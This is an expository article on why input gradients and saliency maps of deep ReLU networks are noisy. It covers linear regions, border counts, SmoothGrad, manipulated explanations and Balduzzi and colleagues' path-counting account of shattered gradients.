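# Shattered and noisy input gradients in deep networks

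## What is an input gradient, and in what senses can it be noisy?

A neural network that classifies images takes in a list of pixel values and returns a score for each class. Its input gradient is the vector of partial derivatives of one output, usually a class score, with respect to every input value. Each entry is the rate at which the score would change if one pixel value rose slightly while the others stayed fixed. Researchers draw input gradients as pictures to find out which parts of an image a classification depends on. Training relies on closely related derivatives, those of the output with respect to units inside the network.

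In deep networks, which have many layers of units between input and output, input gradients are often erratic. They can differ sharply between two images that look identical, and they tend to look grainy when displayed as images. People call both of these properties noise. They also use the word when two networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights have different gradients for the same image. Evidence about one of these properties is not necessarily evidence about another, so each needs a precise definition.

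### From derivative to saliency map

The idea is older than deep image classifiers. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009) defined the "explanation vector" of a data point as the local gradient of the probability that a model assigns to a class. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, carried the idea over to convolutional networks, whose layers slide small filters across the image. They started from a linear model, where the score of an image I is w·I + b and the size of each weight in w shows how much the corresponding pixel counts. The score S of a deep network is not linear, but close to a particular image I₀ a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it:

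S(I) ≈ w·I + b, where w is the derivative of S at I₀.

So w acts as the linear weights for that one image and others very close to it. To visualise w, Simonyan and his co-authors took the absolute value of each entry and, for colour images, kept the largest of the three channel values at each pixel. The result is a saliency map.

These saliency maps contain information about where objects are. Simonyan and colleagues used them to locate objects in a 2013 localisation contest and had a 46.4% error rate, even though their network had learned only from class labels, without outlines or boxes around objects. The winning entry, which trained on object locations, had a 29.9% error rate. Simonyan and colleagues averaged ten maps per image, from ten cropped and mirrored versions, so their published maps were already somewhat smoothed.

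Why differentiate the class score and not the probability? Classifiers turn scores z into probabilities p with the softmax function, and Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, work out what this does to the gradient:

∇pᵢ = pᵢ (∇zᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼ ∇zⱼ).

If pᵢ is close to 0, the factor in front makes the expression tiny. If pᵢ is close to 1, the bracket is close to ∇zᵢ − ∇zᵢ, which is zero. A confident network's probability gradient is therefore close to zero, even when its scores change steeply with the input.

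How noisy a saliency map looks depends partly on how it is drawn. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, counts both the signed derivative and its absolute value as saliency. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) got clearer pictures from absolute values on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They guessed that this was because a dark ball on a bright background and a bright ball on a dark one give the derivative opposite signs. They also found that a few pixels have far larger derivatives than the rest. Unless one caps these outliers (they suggest at the 99th percentile), the map may come out almost entirely black.

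### Why the gradient of a ReLU network jumps

Most of the theory concerns networks of ReLU units. A ReLU unit computes z, the weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant called the bias, and outputs max(0, z). When z is positive, the unit is "on" and its slope is 1. Otherwise it is "off" and its slope is 0. The activation pattern for a given input is the record of which units are on.

Once the pattern is fixed, every ReLU merely multiplies by 0 or 1, and the whole network collapses into a linear function plus a constant. *What training reveals about neural network complexity* (2021) derives this by writing the on/off states of each layer as a diagonal matrix of ones and zeros. With two hidden layers, weight matrices W₁, W₂, W₃ and state matrices S₁, S₂, the network is

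f(x) = W₃S₂(W₂S₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃,

and its gradient, as a row vector, is W₃S₂W₂S₁W₁. The input x appears in the gradient only through S₁ and S₂. Move x without switching any unit and the gradient does not change at all.

*On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (Patel and Montúfar, 2024) describes how a ReLU network divides its input space into linear regions, each made up of all inputs that share an activation pattern. The gradient is constant inside a region and discontinuous at its border, while the network's output is continuous everywhere. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) notes that deep ReLU networks correspond exactly to the continuous piecewise linear functions.

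A network with one input and three ReLU units is enough to see the consequence. Take

f(x) = 2·relu(x) − 3·relu(x − 0.5) + 2·relu(x − 0.6).

| Input x | Units on | f(x) | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 0 to 0.5 | first | 2x | 2 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | first and second | 1.5 − x | −1 |
| above 0.6 | all three | x + 0.3 | 1 |

The function rises overall but dips slightly, from 1.0 to 0.9, between x = 0.5 and x = 0.6. Its output is 0.95 at both x = 0.55 and x = 0.65, but its gradient is −1 at the first point and +1 at the second. Both gradients are correct. Someone who looked only at the gradients would conclude that increasing x lowers the output in one case and raises it in the other, although only a small dip causes the change in sign.

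The example also shows that a gradient is not a measure of importance. At x = −0.1 the gradient is 0, although raising x to 0.5 would increase the output from 0 to 1. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists this as a weakness of raw saliency, because a feature can matter a great deal and still have a gradient near zero wherever the function is locally flat.

Larger networks can have many more regions. The maximum possible number grows exponentially with the number of layers, but Patel and Montúfar cite results that, for random weights under reasonable conditions, bound the expected number by the number of units raised to the power of the input dimension. With a single input, the expected number therefore grows no faster than the number of units. Noise depends on how densely the borders lie near actual data and how much the gradient changes at each one. In a trained image classifier, Smilkov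 and his co-authors saw large changes in the gradient along a path too short for a person to see any difference in the image. The gradient doesn't always change at a border, however. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) points out that if an entire layer is off, neighbouring regions can share one linear function despite their different activation patterns.

Real networks contain other parts, most of which don't change this picture. Training starts from random weights, called the initialization. He initialization, the usual choice for ReLU networks, gives the weights of a layer of N units a variance of 2/N. The 2 compensates for the fact that a ReLU unit is on for about half its inputs at the start of training, which halves the variance of the signal at each layer (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017, *The Shattered Gradients Problem*). Batch normalization shifts and rescales each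 unit's values so that they have mean zero and variance one over the batch of examples being processed. After training it uses fixed stored statistics instead, so it amounts to one more linear step. A skip connection adds a layer's input unchanged to its output, so the layer computes x + F(x) instead of F(x). Networks with skip connections are called residual networks, or ResNets, and feedforward networks without them are called plain networks.

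### White noise, brown noise and two ways of measuring them

In engineering, white noise has independent values at every point, so one value doesn't help predict the next. Brown noise is a running sum of such values, so it wanders, but neighbouring points stay similar. The gradient of the three-unit network is a small example of the second kind. Its slopes 0, 2, −1 and 1 are the running sums of 2, −3 and 2, because each border adds one unit's contribution to the earlier ones.

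We can measure the difference between white noise and brown noise with autocorrelation, the correlation between a sequence and a copy of itself shifted by some number of steps. For white noise it drops to zero at a shift of one step, while for brown noise it declines slowly as the shift grows.

For images, a more convenient tool is the spatial power spectrum, which shows how an image's energy is divided between coarse structure (low frequencies) and pixel-level detail (high frequencies). White noise has equal power at all frequencies, on average, while the power of brown noise is inversely proportional to the square of the frequency. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) summarize the spectrum of saliency maps by the slope of a line. They average the strength of each frequency over 1,000 images and all directions in the image, then fit a straight line to the result.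 The closer the slope of this falling line is to zero, the more fine detail the maps contain.

### Three senses of noise

Variation across inputs is how much the gradient changes from one input to another while the network stays the same. The natural measure is the correlation between the gradients at two inputs, or the autocorrelation along a line of inputs. Balduzzi and colleagues use "shattering" for the loss of this correlation in plain networks before training. As depth increases, the correlation falls towards zero and the gradient, as a function of the input, comes to resemble white noise.

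Graininess across pixels is how much neighbouring pixels differ within a single saliency map, and the power spectrum is the right way to measure it. Most people notice this kind of noise first, and it has not gone away with newer networks. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, still warns that raw saliency maps "tend to be noisy". Graininess does depend on training. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) compares versions of ResNet50, a 50-layer residual network, on ImageNet. The map is noisy after ordinary training but sparse after adversarial training, in which the network learns from images altered to mislead it.

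Variation across training runs is how much the gradient at a fixed input differs between networks that share a design and a dataset but start from different random seeds. Woerl and colleagues measure it by training a few dozen networks and computing the mean and standard deviation of each pixel's gradient across them. Their signal-to-noise ratio is the overall size (Euclidean norm) of the map of means divided by that of the map of standard deviations. For three common image networks on two datasets, the ratio was between 0.44 and 0.59, so the part of the gradient that changed with the seed was roughly twice as large as the part the networks shared.

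Gradients can also vary across runs when the inputs are not images. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) reports a test on networks that plan vehicle routes, with four seeds and so six pairs to compare per model. The stop with the largest gradient was the same in only about half the pairs. For one type of model, however, the broad family of features that dominated the decision was the same 95 to 99% of the time, so how unstable an explanation looks depends on the level of detail at which it is compared.

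### How they come apart

A saliency map can be grainy even when the gradient is stable around the image. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) considers the linear model f(x) = w·x, whose gradient is w for every input. If the weights are independent random numbers, the saliency map is white noise across pixels. SmoothGrad, which cleans up saliency maps by averaging gradients over many slightly altered copies of the image, would change nothing here because every copy has the same gradient.

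The remaining sense of noise is variation across training runs. Fitting a linear classifier is a convex problem, meaning that it has no inferior local minima, so runs from different seeds approach much the same solution. In experiments on small pictures of clothing, Woerl and colleagues found by far the highest signal-to-noise ratios in such convex models. Similarly, *Agree to Disagree* (2021) reports that explanations of deep networks changed with the seed, the order of the training data or the dropout rate (dropout switches off random units during training), while those of support vector machines, an older kind of classifier whose training is also convex, did not. Stacking several linear layers with no ReLU between them gives clearer evidence that convexity matters. The network still computes a linear function, so its gradient is still identical at every input, but the training problem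 is no longer convex, and Woerl and colleagues found that variation across runs increased.

A gradient can also be unstable across inputs but perfectly smooth across pixels. Suppose a network averages all n pixels of an image into one number, the mean brightness m, and applies the three-unit function to m. The derivative with respect to every pixel is f′(m)/n, so each saliency map is a uniform grey. Brightening the image from m = 0.55 to m = 0.65 flips every entry of the gradient from −1/n to +1/n. If the maps show absolute values, as they usually do, this reversal is invisible.

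In convolutional networks the two properties are harder to separate, because one filter is applied to many patches of the same image, much as it would be applied to many different images. Adebayo and colleagues analyse a network with a single 3×3 filter, a ReLU at each position and a sum over all positions. Each pixel feeds into the nine units around it, and the derivative at that pixel is the sum of the filter weights connecting it to the units that are on. Where the image is uniform, the same units are on around every pixel, so neighbouring derivatives are equal. At an edge some units switch on or off and the derivative changes from one pixel to the next, so the saliency map of even an untrained filter traces the outlines in the photograph. They say only that stacked convolutional layers "perhaps" work the same way.

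## How much does the gradient change when the input barely changes?

In the best-known demonstration that input gradients are erratic, Smilkov and colleagues (2017) took a correctly classified image and made a second one by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every input value. The two images look the same to a person. They plotted the derivatives of the class score with respect to the red, green and blue values of one pixel along the straight line from the first image to the second. They divided each derivative by the largest entry in the gradient at that point on the line, to check that the changes were large relative to the whole gradient. The three derivatives swung widely, although the classifier labeled every image on the line correctly.

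The plot follows one pixel along one path, which is enough to show that such swings happen in a trained classifier, but not how common they are in other pixels, images or directions. Part of the movement may come from the denominator, since the largest entry also changes along the path. The plot shows variation across inputs, so it does not by itself explain why a single saliency map looks grainy.

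Smilkov and his co-authors offered that explanation as a conjecture. The grain, they suggested, may come from "essentially meaningless local variations in partial derivatives", in which case a local average should be more informative than the gradient at one point. SmoothGrad approximates this average with n noisy copies of the image:

M̂(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ M(x + εᵢ), with each εᵢ drawn from N(0, σ²),

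where M(x) is the input gradient at x. They saw little improvement beyond 50 copies, and the maps looked best to them when σ was 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values. If that range is 1, the noise in the average is ten to twenty times as strong as the noise on the measured path. The cleaner maps are therefore weak evidence that swings on the scale of the path cause the grain. The authors themselves allowed for other causes, such as noise affecting some textures more than others.

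A change too small to see can still be a large step in input space. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 input values, so noise of 0.01 in each moves the input by about 0.01 × √268,203 ≈ 5.2 in Euclidean distance. If values run from 0 to 1, that is about five times as far as changing one value from 0 to 1 would move it.

### What happens at a border

When a ReLU unit switches on or off, the resulting change in the gradient has a simple formula. Özkan and Hirsch (2026), in *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas*, derive it for movement along a line. Suppose that unit u, with weighted sum z, switches on. Just before the border the gradient of its output is zero, and just after it is ∇z. The network's output depends on u through every path of active units that leads from u to the output. Multiply the weights along each such path, add up the products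 and call the result D. The input gradient then changes by

∇f (after) − ∇f (before) = D ∇z.

In the three-unit network of the previous section, the second unit has ∇z = 1 and a single path with weight −3, so the gradient drops from 2 to −1 as the unit switches on. A unit in an early layer of a deep network can have a huge number of paths to the output. A switch has no effect if a whole later layer is off, but this is rare in a random network. The probability that all units in a layer of 20 are off is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million.

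The total change in the gradient along a segment is the sum of its jumps at the borders the segment crosses. It depends on how many jumps there are and how much they reinforce or cancel one another.

### How many borders lie on a line

Early theory focused on the maximum number of linear regions, which grows exponentially with depth. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar et al., 2014) explains this growth as folding. A layer can map several stretches of its input onto the same range of outputs, so whatever later layers compute on that range is repeated in every stretch.

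Two ReLU units are enough for a fold. The function

T(x) = 2·relu(x) − 4·relu(x − 0.5)

climbs from 0 to 1 and returns to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Applying T to its own output gives two peaks, and each further application doubles the number. Ten applications take 20 ReLU units and cut the interval into 1,024 pieces, whose slopes alternate between +1,024 and −1,024. A step of 1/1,024 is then enough to reverse the gradient.

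The construction that gives a deep network exponentially many regions needs carefully chosen weights, so it doesn't show that deep networks in general have erratic gradients. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases of a sawtooth network of this kind, which destroyed much of the pattern. They then proved that, with random weights and biases, the average number of regions along a line segment is proportional to the number of units times the length of the segment. A unit creates many borders on a line only if its weighted sum crosses zero many times. Ordinary random weights seldom make this happen, so each unit adds a roughly constant number of borders, whatever layer it is in.

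Hanin and Rolnick trained fully connected networks to classify MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and counted the exact number of linear regions along lines through the origin and a training image. At initialization, the number of regions was very close to the number of units. It fell slightly early in training, then recovered, and stayed close to its starting value throughout.

Özkan and Hirsch's formula for wide random networks shows where the ratio of one comes from. With He initialization and biases of variance s², a unit in layer ℓ switches at position t along a line through the origin with density

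ρ(t) = √(2ℓ) s / (π(2t² + ℓs²)),

if t is scaled suitably. The area under this curve is exactly 1, so on average every unit switches once somewhere on the line, however deep it lies. The formula also exposes a weakness in counting along lines through the origin. When the biases are tiny, as they were in Hanin and Rolnick's experiments, most of the switches in an untrained network happen near t = 0, far from any real image.

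Their other measurement, the distance from an input to the nearest border, is more useful here. They computed it for 10,000 random points with the same mean and variance as the digit images. In a network of N units, the average distance stayed roughly between 0.4/N and 1.5/N throughout training, though individual distances varied over many orders of magnitude. Real training and test images gave similar results.

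Later work supports the linear rule. Goujon, Etemadi and Unser (2022), in *On the Number of Regions of Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, extended it to other piecewise linear activations. Under reasonable assumptions, the expected density of regions along a path is at most proportional to depth times width times the number of linear pieces in the activation function, so doubling the depth raises this bound no more than doubling the width. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), a survey, reports that shallow networks had slightly more regions than deep ones in some of Hanin and Rolnick's experiments.

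Counts over the whole input space are harder to use. In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) proved the exact form of the bound from the previous section, which is (TN)ᵈ/d! regions per unit of volume for a network of N units and d inputs, where T is a constant. The bound doesn't depend on depth, and the number of regions stayed far from exponential even when they trained networks to memorize random data. But this formula applies only when there are more units than inputs. Otherwise the bound is 2ᴺ, the same as the worst case. Even for larger networks, the bound is enormous when d is the number of pixels in a photograph.

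The proof of the linear rule requires the gradients of individual units to stay bounded, and the bound that Hanin and Rolnick derive grows exponentially with the ratio of depth to width. A very deep and narrow network could therefore have many more borders. Their experiments used small networks and images of digits, and did not test convolutional networks or photographs.

Even if the number of borders along a line grows only linearly with the number of units, it can still be very large. If the 1/N rule held for an image classifier with a million units, the nearest border to an input would typically be about a millionth away, and a segment of length 5 would cross a great many borders. The rapid swings that Smilkov and his co-authors saw therefore don't require an exponential number of regions. But the number of regions cannot explain the effect of depth. Gradients at different inputs become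 less correlated as a plain network deepens, even though a shallow and a deep network with equally many units meet about the same number of borders on a line. The difference must therefore come from the jumps in the gradient at the borders and how those jumps combine.

### Borders in trained networks

Counting regions also gives a border where the gradient barely changes the same weight as one where it reverses. In *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?*, Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues (2022) tested how much this matters in VGG8 and ResNet18, two convolutional networks, on small colour photographs. They followed 1,024 closed paths, each linking a training image to slightly shifted copies of itself. On each path, they compared the number of regions with a measure of nonlinearity, the area between the network's output and straight lines joining its values at successive images. The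 two were almost unrelated, with rank correlations between −0.15 and 0.27. As they widened a ResNet18 trained on partly wrong labels, the number of regions kept rising, while nonlinearity peaked and then fell. They conclude that the widest networks compute increasingly similar functions on neighbouring regions.

That is good evidence against using region counts to measure complexity, but weaker evidence that gradients are stable. A very fine sawtooth stays close to a straight line, so the area between them is small, but the sawtooth's slope reverses at every tooth.

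Where the borders lie matters too. Patel and Montúfar define the local complexity of a network as the density of borders near its data, averaged over small random shifts of the biases. Write zᵢ for the weighted sum of unit i before its bias, so that the unit switches on when zᵢ exceeds a threshold bᵢ. Then local complexity is approximately

Σᵢ E[ ‖∇zᵢ(x)‖ · ρᵢ(zᵢ(x)) · aᵢ(x) ],

where ρᵢ is the probability density of the shifted threshold, and aᵢ(x) is 1 if an active path leads from the unit to the output and 0 otherwise. A unit contributes most when it is close to switching and its weighted sum changes quickly with the input.

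Patel and Montúfar trained a network with four layers of 200 units on 1,000 digit images. Late in training, the network's local complexity and the average length of its input gradient both fell, and it became harder to mislead with adversarial images. They also prove an inequality connecting local complexity to gradient length, though they found less regular behaviour in other settings. A shorter gradient is not necessarily steadier, because its direction can still change at every border.

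Özkan and Hirsch found that training moves borders. On a small medical dataset, their formula accurately predicted how many switches an untrained network has on segments between held-out examples. After training, there were fewer switches between two examples of the same class and more between examples of different classes. If the same holds for image classifiers, the path from an image to a noisy copy of it should have relatively few switches. Nobody in these studies has checked this for photographs.

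*Neural Expansion* (2026) measured how far an input could move from each of 50 digit images before the cosine similarity between the network's true output and its linear approximation fell below 0.95. In an untrained network, this distance was between 0.2 and 0.4 in every direction. After training, it was about 0.4 in the directions to which the output is most sensitive and about 1.2 in the least sensitive ones, so training extended the linear approximation's usable range mainly in directions that hardly affect the output.

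The density of borders also depends on the task. *Computing Linear Regions in Neural Networks with Skip Connections* (2025) plots every region in some small trained networks. For a target function chosen to provoke overfitting, tiny regions crowded together near the centre of the plot. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) compares four training methods on two-dimensional toy data. An ordinary classifier had the most regions, while a network trained by self-distillation, which uses no labels, had the largest regions on average.

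### Curvature and manipulated explanations

Random noise is a mild test. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, searched instead for the small changes that alter an explanation most usefully for an attacker. They picked two ImageNet photographs at random, computed an explanation map for one of them and used it as a target t. They then adjusted the other photograph x by gradient descent, looking for a nearby image x′ that minimizes

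‖h(x′) − t‖² + γ ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²,

where h is the explanation map, g the network's output and γ a weighting constant. The first term pulls the map towards the target and the second keeps the output where it was.

There is a technical obstacle. Within a linear region the gradient's own derivative is zero, so descent gets no guidance. Dombrowski and her co-authors therefore replaced each ReLU during the search with a smooth approximation,

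softplus(z) = (1/β) log(1 + exp(βz)),

which approaches the ReLU as β grows. Afterwards they tested the altered images on the original network.

Very small changes to 100 photographs made their explanation maps closely resemble target maps. This worked on the VGG-16 network with each of six explanation methods, including the plain input gradient. One picture of a dog produced the map of a cat. The predicted class never changed, and the median change in the output was on the order of 0.001. Three other networks, including ResNet-18, gave comparable results.

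To explain this, Dombrowski and her co-authors consider all the inputs that share one class score. These form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. As an input moves along the surface its score stays fixed, but the direction of the gradient turns wherever the surface bends. On a circle of radius r, for instance, travelling a distance d turns the perpendicular by d/r radians, so a tight curve turns it quickly. For softplus networks whose gradient stays clear of zero, they prove that

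‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ |λ| · d(p, q) ≤ βC · d(p, q).

Here n is the gradient rescaled to length 1, λ is the strongest curvature near the two inputs p and q, d is the shortest distance between them along the surface, and C depends on the weights. As β grows towards the ReLU limit, the right-hand side grows without bound, which reflects the kinks at region borders. The distance along a crumpled surface can also be much greater than the straight-line distance, so d may be large even for two nearly identical images.

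The inequality shows what would keep explanations stable, but because it is an upper limit, the gradient may turn less than a large value on the right allows. The experiment establishes that misleading images exist close to ordinary ones. It does not measure how often a random disturbance has the same effect. Computing the explanation with softplus and a β of about 1 recovered the original map and made new attacks less successful. A later section discusses whether a smoothed map still describes the original network.

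*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) gives a geometric explanation of why training leaves the input gradient so much freedom. If real data lie on a thin surface within the space of all possible inputs, a function's values on that surface fix only its derivatives along the surface. Its derivatives in perpendicular directions can be anything. A network can therefore classify real images well while much of its input gradient remains arbitrary.

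### Smooth activations

Many newer networks use no ReLU at all. GELU, common in transformers, multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal variable is smaller than z. Its slope passes smoothly from near 0 to near 1, so there are no region borders and the gradient never jumps. It can still change extremely fast. For softplus this follows from an identity. Write softplus with parameter β as sβ; then for any positive k,

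sβ(kz) = k · s₍kβ₎(z).

So multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by ten makes its bend ten times as sharp. GELU behaves similarly, since GELU(kz)/k approaches the ReLU as k grows. The gradient's rate of change depends on the weights as much as on the activation function, and in a deep network the sensitivities of successive layers multiply.

*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) compared explanation methods on six image classifiers, including ResNet101, which uses ReLU, and the transformers ViT-Base and DeiT3, which use GELU. The tests used 100 ImageNet images with 50 random perturbations each, changing every input value by at most 0.1. One measure, relative input stability, is the largest ratio found between the relative change in the explanation and the relative change in the input. A value of 20 means that a 1% change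 in the input altered the explanation by about 20%.

| Network | Activation | Integrated Gradients | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | ReLU | 30.3 | 102.3 |
| ViT-Base | GELU | 20.6 | 12.5 |
| DeiT3 | GELU | 42.1 | 40.3 |

Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a straight path, here from a black image to the actual one, and weights them by the change in each pixel. SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients both involve averaging, yet their explanations still shift by much more than the input does. The comparison does not isolate the activation function, because the networks also differ in architecture and training. Which method is more stable also depends on the measure. On ResNet101, SmoothGrad is more than three times less stable than Integrated Gradients in relative terms. But when Myana and colleagues measured the largest absolute change, it was 0.14 for SmoothGrad and 0.69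 for Integrated Gradients, which makes SmoothGrad about five times more stable.

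## Why do gradients resemble white noise as plain networks deepen?

A line through input space crosses about as many borders between linear regions in a deep network as in a shallow one with the same number of ReLU units, yet gradients at different inputs are much less correlated in the deep network. Balduzzi and colleagues explained this using the paths that run from an input, through one unit in each layer, to the output. Two inputs share a path only if every unit along it is on for both, and each added layer makes that less likely. By their calculation, the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs halves with every layer of a plain network with random weights.

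### A network with a single input

Gradients in ordinary training are hard to inspect because they have many dimensions, depend on the loss as well as the network, and are averaged over batches of examples. To avoid these complications, Balduzzi and his co-authors built a network that takes in one number and returns one number, with 200 ReLU units in each hidden layer and random weights. They computed the network's derivative df/dx at 256 evenly spaced values of x between −2 and 2 and plotted it as a curve.

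With one hidden layer, the gradient curve resembles brown noise, and inputs close together on the grid have similar gradients. With 24 layers, the curve looks like white noise. The autocorrelation, averaged over 20 runs, also changes from that of brown noise in shallow networks to that of white noise in deep ones.

The comparison with white noise depends on the grid spacing, which is about 0.016. The gradient of a ReLU network is constant within each linear region, so on a fine enough grid most neighbouring points would have identical gradients, even with 24 layers.

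Mean-centring the units, which subtracts each unit's average over the inputs, also helped the 24-layer network's gradients shatter. Depth makes gradients less alike only if units switch on or off between one input and the next. Without centring, and with all biases at zero, a network that takes a single number x as input cannot shatter at any depth. Doubling a positive x would double every weighted sum and switch no unit, so the gradient would have one value for all positive inputs and another for all negative ones. Hanin and Rolnick gave their networks small random biases to avoid this kind of collapse.

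### With one hidden layer, the gradient is a random walk

The shallow network in this experiment is

f(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ · relu(x − bᵢ),

where the N output weights wᵢ and the biases bᵢ are independent normal variables with mean zero and variance 1/N. Unit i is on when x is greater than bᵢ, and it then adds wᵢ to the slope. The gradient is therefore the sum of the output weights of all units whose bias lies below x:

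f′(x) = Σ wᵢ, over all i with bᵢ < x.

As x increases, it passes the biases one at a time, and each adds a random weight to the gradient, making it a random walk, or brown noise.

To make the connection exact, Balduzzi and colleagues sort the N units by bias and describe an input by t, the fraction of units that are on. The gradient at t is the sum of the first Nt weights, which is a random walk whose N independent steps have mean zero and variance 1/N. By Donsker's theorem, this walk converges to Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk, as N grows.

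The covariance of Brownian motion between times s and t is the smaller of the two, and the same holds for the network's gradients. If s is smaller than t, every unit that is on at s is also on at t, so the two gradients have Ns weights in common. Each shared weight contributes its variance, 1/N, and the others contribute nothing because they are independent with mean zero, so the covariance is s. Dividing by the two standard deviations, √s and √t, gives a correlation of √(s/t). For example, if 100 of the 200 units are on for one input and 110 are on for another, the gradients have a correlation of √(100/110), or about 0.95.

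The walk's steps are evenly spaced in t but not in x. With N = 200, the biases have a standard deviation of 0.07, so if one takes the stated settings literally, nearly all the steps happen within 0.2 of x = 0. Brownian motion describes how the gradient changes as units switch on, but not how quickly they switch on as x changes.

### Counting paths through a deep network

In a deep network, the derivative is a sum over paths. Each path from an input value has a weight, which is the product of the individual weights along it. The path is active if all its units are on. A single unit that is off has a slope of zero, which removes the whole path from the sum. For L layers of N units each,

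∂s/∂xᵢ = Σ_α W_α · A_α(x).

Here α runs over the Nᴸ paths that start at xᵢ, W_α is the weight of path α, A_α(x) is 1 if the path is active and 0 if not, and s is the sum of the last layer's outputs. The formula also gives the derivative with respect to a hidden unit if L counts the layers between that unit and the output.

To find the covariance between the gradients at two inputs, one has to know how path weights are related. Take two paths that start with the same weights, a and b, and then separate, so that their products are abc and abd. The individual weights are independent with mean zero, so the average of the two products multiplied together is

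E[a²b²cd] = E[a²] · E[b²] · E[c] · E[d] = 0.

Any two different paths differ in at least one weight, so the products of the weights along them are uncorrelated, however much the paths overlap. Only the square of a single path's product has a nonzero average. With He initialization, each weight has variance 2/N, so this average is (2/N)ᴸ.

Now multiply the gradient at x by the gradient at x′ and average over the random weights. Every product of two different paths drops out. A path multiplied by itself remains only if it is active for both inputs, so

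covariance = (number of co-active paths) × (2/N)ᴸ.

The shallow case worked the same way, with single units in place of paths.

Balduzzi and his co-authors assume that in every layer half the units are on for each input and a quarter are on for both. They call such inputs "typical datapoints". Each gradient then has (N/2)ᴸ active paths, so its variance is (N/2)ᴸ(2/N)ᴸ = 1. The two inputs have (N/4)ᴸ co-active paths, so the covariance is (N/4)ᴸ(2/N)ᴸ = 1/2ᴸ. Because both variances are 1, the correlation is also 1/2ᴸ, which is Theorem 1 of their paper.

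For example, a network with N = 4 and L = 3 has 64 paths from each input value. Each weight has variance 1/2, so each path's weight has variance 1/8. Suppose that units 1 and 2 are on in every layer for one input, and units 2 and 3 for the other. Each gradient is then the sum of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 active paths, with a total variance of 8 × 1/8 = 1. The two sums share only the path that runs through unit 2 in all three layers. The other seven paths in each sum are uncorrelated with the paths in the other sum, so the covariance is 1/8.

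| Layers | Correlation between typical inputs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.125 |
| 10 | about 0.001 |
| 50 | about 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

Width cancels out of the formula. With ten layers of 200 units, two typical inputs share 50¹⁰, or about 10¹⁷, active paths. Each input has 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ active paths, so only about one in a thousand is shared.

Path counting also shows why crossing the same number of borders changes the gradient much more in a deep network than in a shallow one. For example, a network with a single layer of 1,000 units and one with ten layers of 100 might each have 500 units on. In each network, moving the input might then switch off 100 of these units and switch on 100 others. In the single layer, 400 of the original 500 are still on, so the correlation between the old and new gradients is 0.8. In the deep network, if the changes are spread evenly, each layer keeps 40 of its 50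 active units. A path stays active only if its unit in every layer stays on, so the correlation is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11.

Balduzzi and colleagues connected shattering with the exponential growth in linear regions possible in deep networks. Ordinary random networks lack that growth, but path counting doesn't rely on it, because it depends on which units differ between two inputs, not on how many region borders lie between them.

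### Inputs that are not typical

If a coin toss decided whether each unit was on for each input, a unit would be on half the time for one input and a quarter of the time for both inputs in a pair. Balduzzi and his co-authors acknowledge that not every pair fits this description. Symmetry justifies only the half. Reversing the signs of a unit's weights and bias switches it between on and off, and with symmetric random weights both versions are equally likely, so the unit is on half the time for any given input. For two inputs, the same reversal shows only that the unit is on for both as often as it is off for both. It could be on for both almost never, or as much as half the time, as happens when the inputs are identical. The quarter holds on average in networks with batch normalization, but without it the share of units that are on for both inputs rises with depth.

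Counting co-active paths is still useful for other pairs of inputs. If two inputs activate the same number of units in a layer, and a fraction r of the units active for one are also active for the other, that layer multiplies the correlation between their gradients by r. Typical inputs have r = 1/2. Two nearly identical images might have r = 0.99 in every layer, which would give a correlation of 0.90 after 10 layers and 0.61 after 50. With r = 0.999, it would still be 0.95 after 50 layers. The correlation decays exponentially with depth in all these cases, but the rate depends on how many units switch on or off between the two inputs. Theorem 1 alone therefore can't explain why gradients change so much between an image and a slightly noisy copy, since that also depends on how many units the noise switches in each layer.

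The derivation also has a gap. It averages over the weights while holding the activation patterns fixed, even though the weights determine which units are active. A unit is active because its incoming weights line up with its input, so the incoming weights of active units do not average to zero. In *Tensor Programs II*, Yang (2020) examines a closely related shortcut, the "gradient independence assumption", which treats the weights used to compute derivatives as independent of those used to compute the output.

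Yang proves that, in the limit of very wide layers, the shortcut gives correct results if the output weights are random with mean zero, independent of all other weights, and used nowhere else in the network. The random signs of the output weights then cancel the bias. With He initialization, each layer multiplies the covariance by twice the probability that a unit is on for both inputs. When that probability is 1/4, the factor is 1/2, which agrees with Theorem 1.

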